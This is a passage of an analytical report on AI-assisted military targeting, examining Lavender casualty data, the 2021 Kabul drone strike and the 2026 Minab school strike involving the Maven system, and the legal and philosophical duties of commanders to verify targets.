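The army confirmed that the database exists. Its first statement to +972 Magazine and Local Call did not dispute the findings and described the count as a complex intelligence process. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its response. It now said the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but it gave no other figures. A spokesperson did not immediately explain the change.

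These casualty figures don't measure how well Lavender or the Gospel chose targets. The 53,000 dead include people killed by ground troops, and the reporters had no data on which tool, if any, had proposed each attack. The civilian share of deaths also varied over the war. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025), based on data from the conflict monitor ACLED, puts that share at about 94% from March 2025. A change in tactics could cause such a rise without any change in the models.

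### Several ways to reach the same share

A civilian share of 83% means about five civilians killed for every fighter. Wrong identification is only one way to get there. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, each aimed at one man it believes to be a fighter. These four invented cases all produce the same share:

| Who the men are and who else dies | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Civilian share |
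|---|---|---|---|
| All are fighters at home; five others die in each attack | 1,000 | 5,000 | 83% |
| All are fighters, but half are out; 2.5 others die on average | 500 | 2,500 | 83% |
| Half are fighters; two others die in each attack | 500 | 2,500 | 83% |
| One in six is a fighter; nobody else dies | 167 | 833 | 83% |

In the first case, the model's precision is 100%, and the civilian deaths result from the level of harm commanders were willing to accept. This is a real possibility in Gaza, where the army reportedly authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in an attack on one senior Hamas commander. A heavier bomb would also kill more neighbours even if the target stayed the same.

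Attacks on homes can kill many civilians even when the target is correctly identified. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a study of 884 US and coalition air operations, which linked especially high civilian losses to attacks at night or in the early morning. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explained that forces may find a target more easily at home during those hours, when his family may be there too.

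The two middle cases have identical totals, although the error comes from the software that tracks the men in one and the model that rates them in the other. The ages and sexes of the dead would be weak evidence of which error occurred, because the third case includes 500 men whom the army wrongly took for fighters, but many bystanders are also adult men.

The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that the reported deaths of around 1,700 civilians in the war with Iran cast serious doubt on claims of AI precision. The deaths are a good reason to doubt that the strikes were as precise as claimed, but it is hard to tell from the number alone whether a model, an old map or a commander's decision was responsible.

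### Records that would separate the causes

To separate these causes, an investigator would need to know, for each attack, whom or what the staff meant to hit, how many civilian deaths they expected, which weapon they used and who died. The investigator would also need the model's output, score and threshold at the time, and evidence about the dead that the model had not used.

Suppose the target was a man in an apartment block. If he was a clerk, the identification was wrong. If he was a fighter who was across town that night, the tracking failed. If he died along with eight neighbours, and the target file listed eight expected deaths among them, a commander had accepted those deaths. If the file listed only two, the estimate was wrong or the weapon did more damage than expected.

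Even complete records of this kind would not show whether the model did better or worse than analysts working without it. That comparison requires records of similar attacks that staff prepared without the software, under the same rules and in the same months. An armed force could arrange this by giving the software to some units earlier than others. It would also have to record the attacks it called off because the software had revealed civilians, since casualty monitors cannot count cancelled attacks, which kill nobody. Those records could provide evidence for Palantir's claim to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

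The Israeli army already has the data to check the 37,000 names on Lavender's list against the 47,653 in its database. The database's size makes the reported 90% precision somewhat easier to believe, because 33,300 correct names would be 70% of the people in it rather than nearly all of them. But the check would mean little if staff had added anyone to the database because Lavender rated them highly.

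## What investigations of the Kabul and Minab strikes found

Investigators who can question the staff and read the target file are more likely to learn why an attack killed civilians than those who have only casualty totals. US investigators have examined two mistaken strikes in this way, one in Kabul in 2021 and one on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in 2026. The public findings on Kabul mention no targeting model. For the Minab strike, staff used the Maven Smart System, but the error began in a database record that was years out of date.

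### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul's airport. Three days later, officials had intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla, according to *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023). Analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound. A strike cell in Qatar watched its driver for eight hours, and then a drone fired a missile at the car. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation.

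Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had taken part in the operation. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Axios reported in *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) that he found no violation of law. He thought the intelligence itself was probably sound, but told reporters, including Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the failure was in "the correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" and car.

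The tip about the car was weak evidence because the Corolla is one of the most common cars in Afghanistan. If Kabul had 10,000 white Corollas and one belonged to the attacker, even a perfectly accurate tip would give each car only a one in 10,000 chance of being the right one. Nearly all the remaining evidence had to come from the stop at the supposed compound, and that stop was worth very little as evidence if the analysts had the wrong house.

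Once the analysts believed they had the right car, ordinary acts looked like preparations for an attack. Ahmadi handed over a computer bag, which seemed significant only because the airport bomber, a single example, had used one. He also loaded containers that the analysts took for explosives, but Truthout reports that they held water.

The Washington Times (2021) reported that the inspector general thought the conclusion wrong but "not unreasonable". The cell was tracking several vehicles and had hours to digest data that he had weeks to review. This is a fair defence of the people involved, but a poor one of the procedure, which gave nobody the job of arguing that the driver was innocent. He recommended a way to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing, and better assessment of whether civilians were present. The video shows signs of a child at the compound two minutes before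 the launch.

He also said that his recommendations applied only to urgent defensive strikes in cities, since staff normally gather information over days for other strikes. US intelligence had years to gather information about Minab, but more time helps only if staff use it to look for evidence against their first judgement.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. The inspector general published one page of findings, as The Intercept (2021) noted, and kept the full report classified. The New York Times later sued for Central Command's own investigation and received 66 partly redacted pages, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Still, the error the inspector general described closely resembles the one a scoring model makes when it flags an aid worker for moving like a bomber, and the analysts made it without machine learning.

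### The school's record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab operated openly beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, Straight Arrow News reports. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a September Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

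In 2019 a US intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached commanders, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, an earlier Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. Staff looked at the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

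Accounts differ on how much the analyst understood. Bloomberg's sources describe a remark about changes at the site, but a US official in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* says the analyst had identified the building as a school. If the official is right, the failure to pass on the remark is harder to excuse, because anyone who read it could have seen immediately that it was important.

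The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon is replacing it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. Both are now in use, but the replacement is years behind schedule, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under the Pentagon's April 2026 doctrine.

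MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so a planner who checked the school against the no-strike list may have been using the same database that had the wrong label. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the centre's staff, which stopped its work updating the list.

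Finishing MARS on time might not have corrected the old system's wrong label, because the 2019 remark could have stayed in a separate tool. It would have been more useful to link the tool where analysts write their doubts to the database that planners read. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two systems for remarks on imagery have historically lacked such a link.

Updating records by hand is also slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand old records of targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year.

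Old images explain less of the error than they seem to. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. Those images would date from about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the playground were already there, so they may have shown the evidence if they were sharp enough. A newer image would have helped only if someone had compared it with the label to check whether the label was still correct.

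### Warnings and approvals

Some of the Iranian target records carried warnings that they were out of date and needed review. In July 2026, three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to build target lists for the start of the war, and that doing so contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Straight Arrow News.

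A warning of this kind may have seemed easy to dismiss if it appeared on many records. Suppose 600 of 1,000 target records carry one and each takes two hours to review properly. A staff of 20 working 12-hour shifts would need five days to review them. A commander who wants all 1,000 ready by Saturday can't wait that long, but the staff could start with the buildings most likely to contain civilians. They could also leave any unreviewed building for later in the war, although this would have interfered with the plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

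The commander could also order vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times reported that Central Command did vet targets before the attack on Iran, but Straight Arrow News reported that the old information behind the school strike was not fully re-vetted. Both reports can be true, because a list can be vetted without anyone rechecking every record in it from the beginning.

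Staff had little time to recheck targets. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that staff could now prepare lists of proposed targets in several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. That work includes judging how well each target fits the aims of the operation, but doing it faster could not show staff that a building on the list was a school.

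The file still went through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, confidence that the site was military remained high at every stage. If five reviewers each independently caught 80% of errors, only about one error in 3,000 would get through. But if all five rely on the same incorrect database record, an error that the first reviewer misses because of it will probably get past the other four too. Close to one such error in five would then get through, however many people sign the file.

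A civilian-harm team could have asked which civilians were near the target, because its job includes mapping them. The Biden administration had built up such teams after the Kabul strike. The Los Angeles Times reported that Hegseth's cuts removed roughly 90% of their staff and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

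It is uncertain whether the team would have caught the mistake. If it had started from the same database, it might have mapped the civilians near a military building without noticing that they were inside it. An internet search would have been a better start. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

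### The strike and the dead

Bombs began to fall on Tehran at around 9:40 on the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day. The teachers then phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, and some families were still on their way when the missiles hit. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not establish how many munitions had hit the school.

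DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's death counts from early April, and the Associated Press reports Airwars' counts. The two United Nations counts are from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Press TV's are from Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Straight Arrow News reports the other two.

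| Who counted | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 students |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 among the 157 it identified |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 | 123 |
| UN communication, July 2026 | at least 168 | not given |
| Press TV, November 2026 | 168 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, as Western outlets reported it | at least 182 | at least 168 |

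The last row probably reflects a misunderstanding. The Associated Press describes 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, and some outlets may have mistaken it for the number of children. Airwars' count is the most useful because the group identified people by name, although it had no access to the site and Iran's government controlled much of the information. The matching figures in the table may share sources, so they don't necessarily confirm each other.

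The Iranian school taught boys and girls in separate rooms, and the prosecutor's count of the dead includes 73 boys. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News she doubted that 65 boys had died, as reported, at a girls' school (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

### An inquiry without a published report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike. By March, a preliminary review had found that Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. Central Command then appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, and he submitted his findings in April.

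The Pentagon has published none of its findings on the Minab school strike. In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. On 23 October, EconoTimes described the inquiry as unpublished, and Sputnik's 22 November report on Iran's lawsuits does not mention a release. Nearly everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to shift blame to another office or to the software.

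The military also skipped a review that might have taught it something sooner. The first two stages of its damage assessment check basic matters, such as whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, although staff almost always carry it out after a strike this prominent. A US official told him the independent investigation was meant to replace it. However, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned in interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

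The inquiry exists because the missiles killed more than a hundred children and the deaths became known around the world. If the building had become an empty warehouse instead, the missiles would still have hit their intended target, and the record might still describe it as a Guards facility, now destroyed. Because errors like that could go unnoticed, one known error among more than 1,000 targets is a poor guide to how many records were wrong.

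### What staff thought Maven checked

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that they blamed people, not AI. They said intelligence staff had put the compound on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, then either missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare images and search public records on a scale that people cannot.

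Albergotti's sources seem right about where the error started, and Bloomberg's later reporting agrees with them. The claim about what AI would have done is weaker, because software that can compare images does so only if somebody has set it up for the task or asks for the comparison. According to Albergotti's experts, reviewers who noticed an anomaly would have referred the site for a check by computer vision. But the reviewers had little reason to notice one, so computer vision, the best tool for finding the change, may have depended on a person spotting it first.

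Officials told Bloomberg for its September investigation that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that users often come to understand a tool differently from what its contract states.

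No public evidence shows that a faulty statistical score led to the strike. The school's site entered Maven with other potential targets, already labelled as a Guards facility, and came out among those recommended for the first day. Maven did not find the site by searching for patterns, which is how Lavender reportedly found people. If the software or its users ranked the site highly because the Guards' naval forces were a priority, the ranking followed correctly from a false label. The unpublished report could still reveal a model's error, such as a vision model marking the playground in a recent image as a parade ground, but no public account describes one.

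Even if Palantir's denial is accurate, the company could still have a problem, because an officer could reasonably assume that a platform fusing more than 150 sources of data would detect disagreements between them. At Minab, the platform was unlikely to detect the conflict if none of those sources contained the analyst's remark. The officer would then see a single label with no conflict shown, just as if the software had checked the label and found it consistent.

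An officer who knows that the database lists a site as a naval facility may take Maven's recommendation of the site as independent confirmation, even if the recommendation is based on the same record.

CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. CNN's sources say that the databases contained warnings about old records and that commanders went ahead anyway, whereas Bloomberg's say that staff expected Maven to produce such warnings. Perhaps the commanders saw the warnings and the targeting staff did not. The warnings may also have stayed in the databases without appearing in Maven, so the staff assumed the records were current. The difference matters because better software would help staff who never saw a warning but would do little to stop a commander who saw one and approved the strike anyway.

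Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, EconoTimes reported. Nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. But the person who decided had a file that contained a false label, and apparently had no independent reason to doubt it.

### Checks added after the strike

After Minab, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. The change suggests that Maven did not run these checks before the strike, at least not in this form, although some of its users thought it did. The Pentagon has also introduced a similar AI agent project. Some targeting experts hope that automated comparison with public sources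 such as Google Maps will flag sites for people to examine.

Such a comparison could well have found this school, and it costs little compared with a missile. However, nobody has published how many outdated records the new functions miss or how often they raise false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 target records are outdated and the software flags 40 of those 50, leaving ten unflagged. Staff will miss fewer outdated records if they keep checking the unflagged records as carefully as before, but if they stop because the software has already checked them, those ten will get less scrutiny than the school's record did.

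The staff would need to know which sources the software compares, how old they are, and what share of planted errors it catches. The screen would also have to show which records the software has checked and which it could not check. A village school may not appear on any public map, which would leave the software nothing to compare with the military label.

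## How much a commander must understand, in law and in philosophy

The law of war sets duties about the target, and what a commander must understand about a tool like Maven follows from those duties. No treaty specifies how much the commander must know about such a tool.

### The duty to verify

The main duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat that person as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

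The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but customary law binds states that have not signed a treaty. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the duty to verify as an established customary rule. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, says the duty is likely customary.

"Feasible" usually means practically possible in light of both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may therefore weigh the military burden of a check, although no burden could justify deliberately attacking civilians. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when the civilian lives it saves outweigh its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Suppose a slower method would halve the share of wrong proposals. It would spare one in ten people proposed as targets if two in ten proposals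 were wrong, but only one in 200 if one in 100 were wrong, so the law would be less likely to require it in the second case.

Wolf calls the share of listed people who are there by mistake the "rate of false positives", which could mislead a lawyer who asks developers for the figure. In the invented territory, the strict membership model had a false positive rate of only 2%, but the lawyer would need a different figure, the 28% of people on its list who were there by mistake.

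Delay counts as a military disadvantage, but a commander cannot always use it to justify fewer checks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checks cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument is persuasive when a quota sets the deadline, but it is harder to apply when speed itself has military value, as in an opening attack meant to paralyse an enemy's forces.

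### Why the law sets no number

The law judges a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information actually or reasonably available at the time. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes this standard as distinct from a fixed numerical threshold. Because the standard covers information that was "reasonably available", a commander cannot use her own failure to ask as an excuse. If her staff had measured a model's error rate, she could have learned it by asking. But a commander who made every feasible check and was still deceived has not broken the rule, even if civilians died.

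Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also reject a single threshold of certainty, partly because armed forces do not choose targets that way. For example, some men may seem to be preparing to launch a rocket within minutes, while another man is asleep in a flat that the staff could watch for a week. Even if the probability that they are fighters is 80% in both cases, so that a single threshold would treat them alike, a reasonable commander might attack the first group and wait on the sleeping man, because waiting would carry little risk and could settle whether he is a fighter.

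A numerical threshold would also require a reliable probability, which staffs seldom have, and it could encourage them to stop checking once they reached it. Officers using Lavender did something similar after hearing the 90% figure.

Nobody can say in advance exactly which error rates are lawful. Wolf thinks that an extremely high rate may make attacks indiscriminate if reviewers do not correct it, but he does not say how high. Rules of engagement often require "positive identification", which an article on the Red Cross's law blog, *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), defines as reasonable certainty. The presumption of civilian status is vague in the same way. Intelligence is never free of doubt, so "doubt" must mean more than a bare possibility of error.

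### What a commander has to know

Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the right one. He writes about autonomous weapons, which he distinguishes from decision support, but the duty to verify is the same for both.

To gather and assess the information, the commander or her staff must know what data a proposal is based on and how often similar proposals have been wrong. To decide the target's legal character, they need to understand some of the model's general logic, especially what its builders meant by a label such as "member". To make sure they have the right person, they may need facts from outside the model, such as who is carrying a phone today.

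Verifying a target doesn't seem to require knowing why the model produced a particular output. If the file on the workshop contains recent video of men assembling drones there, the commander can verify the target even if the model's high score is unexplained. She needs to know more about the score when the file contains little else.

Even a full list of the reasons for a score might not establish a person's status. Wolf distinguishes features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxies that accompany such features. A uniform is a reliable proxy where armies make their soldiers, and only their soldiers, wear it, but membership of a chat group is a much weaker one.

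The commander does not have to know all this personally, because Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Wolf quotes the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia as saying that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets. A system falls short of that if an analyst's doubt about a school never reaches the people planning the strike.

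The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, goes further in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It says that users must be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs, and that relying on one output alone is unlikely to satisfy the law. Human Rights Watch says that a military cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not understand well enough.

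These positions are more convincing if "understanding" means knowing when and how often the system goes wrong than if it means tracing every calculation. On the second reading, they would rule out a vision model even when an analyst checks each detection against a clear picture. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* is closer to the first reading, arguing that the duty to verify includes making sure the AI system is accurate and reliable.

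### A file with a score and no reasons

Suppose the staff in the invented territory send their commander a file on a 30-year-old man. It contains his name, photograph, address and phone number, a membership score of 96 out of 100, and a note that a listener heard a male voice on the phone. It gives no reason for the score. The staff propose to bomb his flat that night.

The commander asks how often people with such scores turn out to be members. If nobody has checked, she has little idea how reliable the score is, and the file contains almost nothing else. Suppose investigators checked a random sample of these people and found that 85% were members. She then asks what "member" means and learns that a third of the members are clerks and teachers in the group's civilian offices. If the model flags them as readily as it flags fighters, the chance that this man is a fighter is about 57%, even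 after the voice check.

That leaves serious doubt, so Article 50 requires her to treat him as a civilian. Further checks are also feasible, because he sleeps at home every night and the staff could watch him for a week.

Suppose an informant who does not know that the army is interested in the man now reports seeing him launch drones. If such a report is ten times as likely about a fighter as about anyone else, the probability that he is a fighter rises to about 93%. The commander would then have evidence of his conduct as well as his resemblance to fighters. That alone would not make the attack lawful, because she would still have to confirm that he is the man in the flat and weigh the expected harm to his neighbours.

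Seeing the reasons for the score would have helped the staff look for an innocent explanation. If the display had shown that he used nine phones in a month and was in contact with six known fighters, an analyst might have discovered that he repairs phones for a living. Without those reasons, the analyst would not know which facts needed explaining.

### Whether an unexplained score can justify killing

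Some critics object to such systems even where existing law might permit them. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until new rules are in place. They want these rules to prevent such systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, partly to protect human dignity. They write for Article 36, which campaigns for restrictions on weapons.

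One argument for this view is that deliberately killing a person requires a reason that applies to him, one that the killer could state and others could dispute. An unexplained score gives no such reason.

Philosophers of law discuss a similar problem about statistical evidence. Suppose soldiers know that 95 of the 100 men in a camp are fighters but cannot tell which five are not. One man walks out. The chance that he is a fighter is 95%, but it seems wrong to shoot him on that basis alone, since the soldiers know nothing about him in particular.

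This example suggests that opacity is only part of the problem, because the reasoning about the camp is transparent. A points system that anyone could read would be open to the same objection. Applied strictly, the objection would also rule out shooting at someone for wearing a uniform, since some people in uniform are not soldiers. A critic can answer that armies issue uniforms to mark their members, which explains why the correlation holds. No comparable explanation connects changing phones with being a fighter once a whole population is displaced.

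A different objection concerns the commander's own judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach US Army officers, draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. People develop it by deliberating, so officers who repeatedly defer to software may lose it, even if the software is accurate. They do not oppose such tools, and they accept that ignoring a useful one could be imprudent. They decline to assess whether Israeli officers in Gaza lost any practical wisdom, so their claim is a plausible prediction, not a finding. An armed force could reduce the risk by having its staff develop some targets without the software.

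### Dogs, informants and analysts

The main reply to the critics is that commanders have always relied on sources whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque systems to war dogs. A handler cannot see why a dog behaves as it does, but after long training can often tell when it may misbehave. Wood adds that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, observes that staffs often use tools they do not fully understand. They trust these tools because someone has calibrated them, procedures limit their use, and colleagues check and challenge the results.

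Wood sets a demanding standard for handlers. They would help train the system and investigate its failures, learn what data it uses, and try to trick it. They would refuse to use it in conditions that seemed unsafe, and would be responsible for the outcome. An officer who only receives a list of names does not meet this standard.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that nobody could understand from those that are merely too large, or change too often, for anyone to review in full. They argue that people with well-trained judgement and a minimum of knowledge can use both kinds responsibly. In their example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a user who watches the footage sees no weapon. The user can catch this mistake because it is visible, but footage of the man in the invented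 file would not show whether he was a clerk or a fighter. Wood and Rebera also describe judgement as a finite resource, which makes their approach harder to apply when reviewers have hundreds of nominations a day.

The reply succeeds against the claim that a commander must be able to see inside a model. But a targeting model's reliability is harder to establish by testing than a dog's or an informant's, and its mistakes are more damaging. Wood himself points out that a networked system can spread one failure across many platforms. Suppose 50 analysts each prepare 100 files, and one of them wrongly believes that civil defence workers are fighters. The mistake affects at most 100 files, and a colleague may notice that these differ from the rest. If a model prepares all 5,000 files and has learned the same mistake, every file can be affected, and comparing them will not reveal it. However, developers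 who find the mistake can correct it everywhere at once.

Staff can also question people, which they cannot do with a bare score. They can ask an informant where he was standing, who else was there and whether he owes the suspect money, and they can ask an analyst what evidence would change her mind.

Dog handlers also get quicker feedback than military staffs do. A handler sees at once that a dog has attacked the wrong man, and when a search dog reacts to a bag, somebody opens it. A staff that bombs a flat may never find out who was inside.

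Familiarity can give officers confidence without the knowledge to support it. Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge, and says that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would. But he concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what their animals will do. An officer who has worked with a model for months may likewise trust it without being able to predict its outputs well, and developers may retrain the model overnight, which could change how it behaves.

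The comparison with dogs and informants therefore works better for recognising vehicles than for scoring people, because it depends on tested reliability, which the scores usually lack.

### Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff doubts that reliability is enough even where staff can measure it, because past performance offers little assurance in a new situation. Some outputs, such as a forecast of what the enemy will do next, also can't be checked when they are made. He accepts ordinary reliability testing for models that identify objects, since people can compare their output with the sensor data. For other systems, he proposes measuring how well the software, the staff and their procedures together fit their environment.

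The table groups his 13 measures and adds a question about the workshop for each group.

| Kind of fit | What Pfaff would measure | A question about the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Accuracy at the right level of detail; efficiency and survivability; adaptability to new data; detection of anomalies; display of uncertainty; intelligibility | Can the staff see that the image is three days old and the detection uncertain? |
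| Inference | Plausibility; coherence with other knowledge; fit with current conditions; usefulness for action | Have the staff compared "drone store" with "repair yard at harvest time"? |
| Output and adaptability | Quality of decisions; response to feedback; capacity to reconsider | If troops later find tractor parts, will anyone recheck similar files? |

These measures could expose failures that an accuracy test would miss. For instance, the plausibility measure requires staff to list competing explanations and score how well each accounts for the evidence, a step that was missing in Kabul.

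However, several of the measures depend on the staff's own opinions. Pfaff also recommends "cognitive resonance", a concept he takes from two other researchers, which is how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Pfaff warns that trust based on experience can reinforce bias, but this measure could do the same. For example, the Kabul strike cell might have rated software highly if it kept finding signs of a bomb in the white Corolla.

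Pfaff also considers a fit good enough if it is better than any competitor's. An armed force could meet that standard by adapting faster than its enemy, even if it killed many civilians. He wants designers to build in legal and ethical constraints, but none of the 13 measures directly counts civilians the force attacked by mistake.

Membership scores do not fit neatly into either of Pfaff's categories. Whether a man belongs to an armed group is a matter of fact, like whether an object is a tank, but usually no image could settle it. Pfaff's measures would encourage the staff to consider other explanations for the man's behaviour, but the error rate would still be unknown.

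### Commanders and institutions

Pfaff leaves open who should answer for a mistake when people and software together produced the knowledge behind it. At present, commanders are responsible for what they should have known, which might discourage them from using systems they cannot fully understand. If they were responsible only for what they could know, people might use a machine's opacity to excuse human failures.

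Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (April 2026) that the main problem was a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not that process included AI. The Minab investigation was still under way when she wrote. After 2022, and before Hegseth's cuts, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm.

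She gives both a military and a humanitarian reason for such work. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. The second finding is a correlation, and better intelligence could have produced both improvements.

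Crootof's argument also fits Lavender, because the officers followed a procedure that let them skip the checks. Still, the phrase "not AI" separates the software from the institution too neatly. A Völkerrechtsblog post objects that targeting systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions, so human error may not be separate from the systems.

The shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 shows how hard the separation can be. Crootof says the combat system of the USS Vincennes mislabelled the aircraft as a fighter and the crew deferred to the system. Kahn and colleagues say the system was right and the crew rejected its output. In both accounts, the ship had data contradicting what the crew believed.

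Crootof also wants to compensate civilians who are harmed by accident. People are criminally liable for war crimes only if they acted wilfully, and states are responsible only for wrongful acts. She considers both standards appropriate, but they leave the victims of accidents without a remedy. The gap may be a little narrower than she suggests, because a state that skips a feasible check has breached its duty even if nobody intended harm, but victims seldom have a court where they can prove the breach.

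A compensation scheme would give armed forces a financial reason to avoid mistakes, and the claims would give targeting staffs some of the feedback they lack. The scheme would work poorly if those forces themselves decided which deaths to acknowledge, as US Africa Command's record in Somalia suggests.

### What each remedy would fix

Several practical changes could help a commander meet the duty to verify. Each deals with a different failure.

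| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Showing provenance | Old evidence that looks current; one source counted twice | A recent and well-documented mistake |
| Marking machine-derived intelligence | A model's guess mistaken for an analyst's finding | A wrong output that everyone knows came from a model |
| Reporting error rates by setting | Trust in an average that does not apply locally | Errors in settings that nobody has tested |
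| Requiring independent evidence | Wrong scores and misleading labels | Sources that secretly share an origin |
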